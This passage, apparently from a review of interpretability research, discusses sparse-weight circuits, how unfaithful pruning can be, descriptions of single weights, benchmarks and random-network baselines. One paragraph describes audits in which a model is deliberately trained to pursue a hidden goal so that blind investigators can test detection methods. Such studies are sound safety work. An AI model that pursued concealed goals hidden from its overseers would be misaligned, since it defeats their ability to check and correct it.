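The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw them all in one diagram. In the first layer, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

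This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the model. The description therefore explains what these components do in this task, but they may have other roles. When the team checked the nodes on ordinary code, only some had the same meaning everywhere.

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another list. The circuit marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average to a threshold, and if the average is higher, the model predicts two closing brackets.

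The team could predict when the model would fail because it averages opening brackets over the tokens instead of counting them. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.2. A nested list with two opening brackets among its first 8 tokens has an average of 0.25, so the model closes it correctly. If the list continues to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1, and the model treats it as a flat list. As predicted, the model failed on long nested lists. The team also made it close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list.

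This is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because the prediction could have been wrong. The team also confirmed the failure on long lists in the full model, before any pruning, and in dense models of similar ability. Studying the circuit therefore helped predict a failure in models that were not trained to be sparse.

However, these examples are favourable, because the team chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the components left out of the description add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". They did not test whether people outside the team could follow the circuits.

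### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. The wider model had more units available and fewer connections per unit. Selecting for a low total number of weights, as a measure of simplicity, would have ruled it out.

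Gao and colleagues have so far had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and commercial models have billions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. They therefore don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. Instead, they suggest studying small sparse models for patterns that also occur in large dense ones, or training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow task such as refusing harmful requests.

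It may also be possible to find small circuits without training a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a finished dense model and approximate a table of its weights, $W$, as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit with few inputs and few outputs. Circuits built from these units had fewer edges than circuits from other methods for breaking up a dense model, at the same overall accuracy. The team tested models with up to 27 billion weights but replaced only one table in the largest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a dense model's ordinary neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Dense models may therefore be less tangled than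 they appear, although neither result shows that people find the smaller circuits easier to understand.

### A small circuit can be the wrong one

Pruning searches for any small circuit that does the task, which may not be how the full model does it. Drori tested this by pruning a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after a sentence about a girl. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. This difference in size is slightly reassuring, but if pruning can find a mechanism for a nonsense task, it can also find a false one for a real task.

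Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. In every sentence used for pruning, the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced circuits that used the second rule, which fails whenever both people are of the same sex. The full model was right about 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been using that rule.

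Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would have given a clear but incorrect description of what the node does in the full model.

Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. The models had only two layers, and Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it also gave much larger ones, with around 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Keeping circuits small therefore conflicts directly with keeping them faithful, and researchers who report only size will tend to favour smaller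 circuits.

A reply to Drori's post proposes a stricter test, in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep and an opposing algorithm removes a subset of the others selected to make the circuit fail. Ordinary pruning can produce a false circuit that works only because two of the removed nodes have effects that happen to cancel out. The opposing algorithm would remove only one of them, so the circuit would fail.

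### Interpreting single weights

A circuit describes how a model does one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether when a weight matters can be described briefly across all the text a model handles.

In one experiment, researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each as a short program. For one weight, the best description was that the current word is "import" or "from".

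To score a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ said it mattered, then did the reverse:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0} \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the full model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ is the loss when the weight remains only where $f$ applies, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it remains only where $f$ doesn't apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse.

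Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight only where its description applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the description does not apply reduces the rise to 0.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description that applied to more than half of the text failed automatically, because otherwise one that always applied would have a perfect recovery of 1.

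The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text and the share that passed reliably across ten more samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

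The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training data. The sparse one had about six times as many weights with a reliable description as the dense one. Without the dense models as controls, nobody could have judged whether 35% was high or low, or how much of it was due to sparsity.

Part of the gap may come from noisy measurement. A single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, so its score is noisy and less likely to pass ten times. But sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The absolute percentages are less dependable, because they changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

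Even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have lacked one only because the short programs could use nearby words but not meaning. A successful description specifies when a weight matters, not what it does. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, such as one-digit numbers and three-digit numbers. A reader would still have to work out how the nine combine, and no experiment has tested whether people can.

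### Benchmarks, descriptions and audits

Most current evaluations of this kind of research involve no human subjects, so they are functionally grounded. Three prominent benchmarks test different things.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests whether a method finds the parts of a model that cause a behaviour. In one test, entrants submit circuits of several sizes. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, the score is the area under a curve that shows how faithfully circuits of each size reproduce the behaviour, so a method can't win by being accurate only with a huge circuit. In the other, entrants say where the model stores a concept, and the evaluator changes it there and checks whether the output changes as expected. A method that learns from labelled examples did best on this second test, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary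 neurons.

*SAEBench* (2025) evaluates sparse autoencoders on how accurately they reconstruct a model's activity and on practical tests, such as whether someone can use them to remove gender bias from a classifier. *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to make its output express a chosen concept. It found that simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders.

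That finding may depend on how researchers choose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used known examples to select and label features, and the same kind of autoencoder then performed nearly as well as the benchmark's reference method, a standard form of retraining. They also found that steering may not need very sparse features. Making the description sparser may therefore not help someone who wants to control a model.

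None of these benchmarks shows that a person understands the result. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to steer a model, because steering is then the real task. But if the claim is about understanding, the scores are only proxies for it.

Evaluating descriptions of features comes closer to testing understanding. In the usual procedure, one language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. This is a simulation test with a language model as the subject, and it can grade descriptions of thousands of features. The experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues are human-grounded versions of this test and are much more expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000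 units would cost about $25,000.

An audit with a planted objective can be application-grounded because it resembles the real work of checking a model before release. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and investigators who don't know the goal try to find it. The first team knows the right answer, so it can check what the investigators find. Kaur and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale when they planted faults, which most of the data scientists in their study missed.

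An audit, in which investigators look for a model's hidden goal, tests an interpretability method only if it includes the right comparisons. Some investigators should work without the method, since they might find the goal just by talking to the model. Some models should have no hidden goal, so that the experimenter can count false alarms. To test whether simplicity helps, researchers could plant the same goal in a sparse model and a dense model of equal ability, then compare how often investigators find it. Even then, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

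### Random networks and known answers

An interpretability score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model that has learned nothing would get. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these models, had a language model describe 100 features from each, and graded the descriptions.

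In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider for small models than for large ones. As a further control, the team fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and its score fell almost to chance, so the grading was at least somewhat informative.

The random models' features were usually active on only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds to a single word is very easy to describe, and even a random network preserves some information about which word it received. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. The test therefore gives high scores to simple features whether or not the model learned anything. A team that chose methods by this score might end up with features that are easy to describe but useless for explaining what the model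 does.

Some measures of interpretability distinguish trained networks from random ones better than others. *SAEBench* compares a trained model of about a billion weights with a random one. Descriptions of the trained model's features scored only slightly higher, but the trained model did much better on most of the other measures, including one that tests whether a few features are enough to identify a known concept. By testing a random network first, a researcher could learn which scores are worth reporting.

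Artificial data with a known answer allow an even more direct test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 of them at a time to imitate a network's activity, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

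Someone who saw only the 71% would think the autoencoders had mostly worked. The exact percentages may not carry over to real networks, which may not be built from features in the way the artificial data were. But when a method fails on data constructed to satisfy its assumptions, people need a good reason to trust it elsewhere.

The same team also tested real language models, using autoencoders with one part held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for description quality, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. For making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. One version could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it had learned something. Even so, full training added only 0.03 to the description score, which suggests that score is a poor measure of what training achieved.

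### Standards for a claim about a network

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The bracket circuit does well on falsifiability and prediction, because it implied that the model would fail on long lists, a prediction that could be proved wrong. Reproducibility needs its own test, because in Drori's experiment, pruning the same model for the same task produced circuits with different rules.

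Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation model to explain how such disagreements arise. If every doctor in the data is a man, a neuron that is active for doctors could represent the profession or the sex. Only the first would suggest that the model is biased. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two, so the researcher needs sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs. Drori's sentences about two people of the same sex served the same purpose for the pronoun circuits.

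The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a broader checklist: whether a method identifies the parts that affect a behaviour, how much of the behaviour they explain, whether the result is stable, whether the parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. It also recommends comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. This comparison matters especially for small circuits, whose nodes may seem important only because removing almost any nodes would do damage.

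The last item calls for a test with people, but the survey's specific advice for circuits mentions written descriptions and the balance between sparsity and how much the circuit explains, which a researcher could report without such a test. The bracket circuit would be a good place to start. One group could see its diagram, a second only examples of the model's answers, and a third a dense model's much larger circuit for the same task. Each group could then predict how its model will close new lists, including long ones. If the first group did no better than the third, the 16-fold reduction in size would not have made the circuits easier to use.
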